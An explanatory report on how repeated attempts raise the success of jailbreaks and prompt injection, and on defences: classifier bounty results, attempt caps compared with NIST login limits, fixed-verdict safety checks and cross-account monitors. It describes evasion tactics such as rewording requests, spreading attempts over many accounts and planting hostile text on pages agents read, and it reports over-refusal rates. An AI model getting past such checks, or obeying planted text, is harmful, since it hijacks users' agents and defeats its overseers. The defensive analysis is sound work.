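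For these attackers, the few requests or texts with a high p matter more than the average p, especially if the defender also caps attempts. Over ten attempts, an attacker has an 89% chance of success if p is 20%, but only a 1% chance if p is 0.1%.

Developers lower p by training the model to refuse and by adding classifiers that screen requests and answers. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tested several versions of Anthropic's classifiers in a bounty programme. Participants looked for a single technique that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A technique that worked on more than five of the eight counted as a high-risk vulnerability. Participants found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts on the previous generation of classifiers, and one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts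 on the newest version.

At the old rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The newest version is therefore probably better, but these counts alone don't prove it. As in the agent-hijacking contests, the rates aren't values of p. On an intermediate version, expert testers outside the programme found techniques that worked on most of the questions, although this took substantial effort and automated tools.

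Classifiers also stop harmless requests. In a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest version flagged 0.05% of queries, compared with 0.38% for a system Anthropic researchers had described a year earlier. Some flagged queries may have been harmful, so wrong refusals would have affected at most 0.05% of traffic.

Those refusals affect some users more than others. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the paper on the earlier system, gives a false-positive rate of 1.5% on chemistry questions from MMLU, a general exam-style test, and 26% on chemistry questions from GPQA, a much harder test for specialists. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of resistance to attacks.

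Anthropic knowingly accepted many more false positives when it launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the alternative was to delay the release by weeks or months. Blocked queries went to a less capable model, so users could still get an answer. An update in August 2026 cut the number of queries redirected this way by about 85% in Anthropic's own tests. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the less capable model, so professional biologists can't yet use Fable 5 for their research.

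At launch, Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, according to Anthropic. This figure includes requests that the company wanted to block, so it is not a false-positive rate. In a post on cybersecurity, Anthropic says it blocks a "safety margin" of mostly harmless requests as a precaution. A wider margin catches more disguised attacks but also stops more ordinary work, which can drive customers away. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes requests between models, says his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of these interventions. The same article reports that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session after a September update.

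### Capping the number of attempts

Success rates by number of attempts show how much a perfectly enforced cap would help. In the prompt-injection test of Claude Opus 4.5, a cap of ten attempts would have roughly halved attackers' success rate compared with 100 attempts. A real cap may help less, depending on whether it counts attempts by request, by account or by planted document.

A limit on attempts per request is easiest to apply to a system's own retries. If a loop retries refusals as though they were errors, and each attempt has a 5% chance of success, lowering the limit from ten attempts to two cuts the attacker's chance from about 40% to 9.8%. Ordinary users lose some reliability, because at a random error rate of 10%, one step in 100 will fail twice and stop. The limit is harder to apply to requests that users send, because the service has to recognise when two differently worded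 requests are for the same thing. Best-of-N jailbreaking changes the text on every attempt, so a count of exact copies would miss it.

A limit per account avoids this problem by counting all of a user's refused requests, whatever they ask for. Suppose a service suspends an account after five refusals in a month. An attacker with a p of 1% then has about a 5% chance of success per account. If the service wrongly refuses 0.05% of harmless requests at random, a user who sends 1,000 a month has about a 1 in 5,800 chance of being suspended. But wrong refusals cluster on particular subjects. At the 26% rate for specialist chemistry questions, a chemist would reach the limit after about 19 questions.

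The attacker can get around the limit by opening 20 accounts, which allows 100 attempts and restores the 63% chance. The limit still helps if opening an account requires money, effort or proof of identity, but it offers little protection if an email address is enough.

Per-account limits don't protect against malicious instructions on a public web page, because the attempts come from the victims' accounts. If 1,000 users' agents each read the page once, and each reading has a 0.1% chance of hijacking the agent, the attacker has a 63% chance of hijacking at least one agent. To limit these attempts, the service would have to count readings of the page across all its users. A limit of 50 readings would reduce the attacker's chance to 4.9%.

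A limit on how many times agents can read any page would also block popular harmless pages, so counting would have to begin only after a reading raised suspicion. The attacker could still put the text on several pages, and agents from different companies would not share a count unless the companies cooperated. A vandal could get a harmless page blocked by adding suspicious text to it.

Limits on login attempts are a well-tested precedent. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, part of the US standards agency's guidelines on digital identity, generally allows at most 100 consecutive failed attempts with a given login method on one account. The service must then disable that method until the user sets it up again. NIST chose 100 to balance the chance of a correct guess against the number of legitimate users who would need account recovery. One hundred different guesses at a six-digit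 code have a one in 10,000 chance of success.

The comparison with AI models fails in several ways:

- The designer of a six-digit code knows the chance of a correct guess and can reduce it by adding digits. A developer can only estimate p, and it varies between requests.
- A login system knows whether a password is wrong. An AI service can count refusals, but some of these are mistakes, and the count misses every attack that the model grants.
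- A password thief usually needs to get into a particular person's account, while a jailbreaker can use any account.
- NIST recommends resetting the count after a successful login, since that suggests the right person is using the account. An AI service can't infer from one harmless request that the user's other requests are harmless.

Fingerprint and face recognition are a closer parallel, because measurements of the same person vary. NIST requires that these systems mistake one person for another no more than once in 10,000 comparisons. After five consecutive failures, the system must wait at least 30 seconds before each further attempt, and after 50 it must disable the method. (The limits are ten and 100 for systems that meet NIST's requirements for detecting fakes.) Fifty independent attempts at the maximum error rate would give an impostor about a 0.5% chance of being accepted.

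That error rate applies to people who make no effort to imitate the user. For deliberate fakes, NIST recommends an acceptance rate below 7%. If every attempt had an independent 7% chance, an attacker would have a 52% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. In addition to capping attempts, NIST allows biometrics only in combination with a physical device. An AI service could likewise combine a cap with a safeguard that repeated attempts don't weaken, such as a rule that an agent can't email files to strangers.

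### Safety verdicts that stay the same

Suppose a safety check lets 5% of hostile texts through, and the model has a 20% chance of obeying a text each time it gets through. A single attempt then succeeds 1% of the time. If the check makes a new random decision on each attempt, 100 attempts with the same text have a 63% chance of at least one success. If the check always gives the same text the same verdict, 95% of texts never get through, and the model will almost certainly obey each of the other 5% at least once in 100 attempts. The overall chance of success is therefore about 5%, and further attempts with the same text can't raise it above 5%.

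More generally, let q be the share of texts that the check allows and m the chance that the model obeys a text that passes. After N attempts with one text, the chance of at least one success is

- 1 − (1 − qm)^N if the check makes a new decision each time
- q[1 − (1 − m)^N] if its verdict is fixed.

As N grows, the first expression approaches 100% and the second approaches q.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that developers should keep the safety check separate from the model's answer and make its verdict deterministic, because otherwise each new attempt also resamples the safety decision. On Gemma 2 9B, a check generated in the same sampled output as the answer stopped 99.8% of attempts but failed at least once on 12 of 100 requests. A separate classifier stopped only 95.6% of attempts but failed on fewer requests, 10 of 100.

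Each figure comes from 10,000 attempts. Only about 20 got past the combined check, but they defeated it on 12 requests. The separate classifier was defeated on 10, although about 440 attempts got past it. Most of those must have involved the same few requests, since an even spread would probably have defeated it on most of the 100. The difference between 12 and 10 is too small to show which check is safer, but the results do show that the share of attempts a check stops is a poor guide to how well it withstands repeated attempts.

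When the researchers turned off random sampling, the number of requests on which attacks succeeded fell from 12 to 0 with the combined check, but only from 10 to 9 with the separate classifier. With no defence, it fell from 97 to 74, so the loss of variety in the model's answers probably explains only part of the drop for the combined check.

A developer can make a safety check give nearly constant verdicts on the same input by running it at temperature 0. Saving the first verdict and reusing it is more reliable, because rounding differences can't change a saved verdict. When an attacker plants text in a document, the check also has to judge the document on its own. If it judges the whole conversation, the same document may get a different verdict for each agent that reads it.

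Attackers can still get a new verdict from a fixed check by changing the text. Hughes and colleagues' attack similarly still worked at temperature 0 when they varied the requests. In the example with a 5% pass rate, 100 texts with independent verdicts would bring the chance of success back to 63%. The true figure will usually be lower, because variations of one request are similar and will often get the same verdict. A fixed verdict therefore helps most when the text stays the same between attempts, as with automatic retries or a planted page that agents keep rereading.

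Checks on the model's answers can't provide the same protection, because each attempt may produce a different answer that needs a new check, while the result for the request can stay the same. The newer classifiers that Cunningham and colleagues tested check the request first, then check the answer together with the request, which makes disguised answers easier to recognise.

A fixed check repeats its mistakes, so ordinary users can't get past a wrong refusal by retrying. If a check makes a new decision each time and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless requests, only one request in 10,000 will be blocked twice. If the verdict is fixed, the whole 1% stays blocked until the user rewords the request or a person reviews it. Wrong approvals also persist, so the operator needs a way to revoke them. Zhang and colleagues measured only the effect on attacks, not how often a separate check would refuse harmless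 requests.

Human approval can vary between attempts too. NIST no longer accepts a login method in which users compare two codes and then approve the login on their phone, because users may approve without comparing the codes. It cites "authentication fatigue" attacks, in which an attacker sends many requests and the user may approve one to make them stop. An agent that keeps asking for permission to do the same thing could wear down its user in the same way. The operator could prevent this by making the user's first refusal final for that task.

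### Detecting repeated attempts

An attacker with a low p usually fails many times before succeeding, and those failures leave evidence. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p or gets the attacker banned with probability d, and otherwise the attacker tries again. The retry formula p/(1 − r) applies here too, with r, the chance of another attempt, equal to 1 − p − d. The chance of success before a ban is therefore

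p/(p + d).

If p is 0.1% and d is 1%, the attacker has a 9.1% chance of succeeding before the ban. If p is 50% and d is still 1%, the chance is 98%, because the first or second attempt will probably work. Detection is therefore most useful against attacks with a low p.

The same formula applies to a planted document if the service blocks it for every user as soon as one reading triggers an alert. With a p of 1% and a 20% chance of detection per reading, the attacker has only a 4.8% chance of success, however many agents would have read the document. But detection has to be quick, because an attacker making ten attempts a second could make 864,000 before a review at the end of the day.

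Developers already look for patterns across requests. Anthropic investigates patterns of violations and may act against the accounts involved. For Fable 5, it combines classifiers, which can stop an answer immediately, with access controls and offline monitoring.

If the attacker uses several accounts, the service also has to recognise that requests from those accounts are related. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built a monitor to catch harmful tasks that an attacker has split between accounts. Besides scoring each conversation separately, as an ordinary monitor does, it groups similar conversations from different accounts and passes suspicious groups to a language model for review. They tested it by mixing simulated cyberattacks with ordinary conversations.

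| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Single conversation | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Single conversation | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |

An attack counted as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests, even if others had already succeeded. By this measure, the monitor that compared accounts caught more attacks for a similar number of wrong refusals, but its advantage shrank as harmless traffic grew very large. A real service may have far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one.

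The monitor also detected repeated jailbreak attempts. For two months, six testers with full access to its workings attacked successive versions, making more than 100,000 attempts under 1,159 user names. They often changed user names and then reused variants of the same jailbreak. The monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity accumulated across sessions, but within a single conversation, more activity had this effect only in the early stages. Brown and colleagues say that an attacker who works very hard to disguise the requests can still avoid detection.

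Wrong refusals are the main drawback of this detection for ordinary users. At the 1.47% rate, a service with a million harmless conversations a day would refuse about 14,700 of them. The extra delay was negligible for about 99% of traffic, because the monitor rarely triggered the reviewing model. A service could reduce the harm from false alarms by having a person review suspicious cases before it suspends anyone, but the attacker could keep trying during the review.

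*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) argues that a service can't keep wrong refusals low and protect strongly against retries unless it has a reliable way to link accounts or some other safeguard. Identity checks are one way to link accounts, and they can also spare legitimate specialists from refusals. Anthropic manually vets some users and gives them access to models without the usual classifier restrictions. Anyone who stole one of these accounts would gain the same access, so the company also pays outside firms to look for leaked credentials and new jailbreaks on public forums and black markets.
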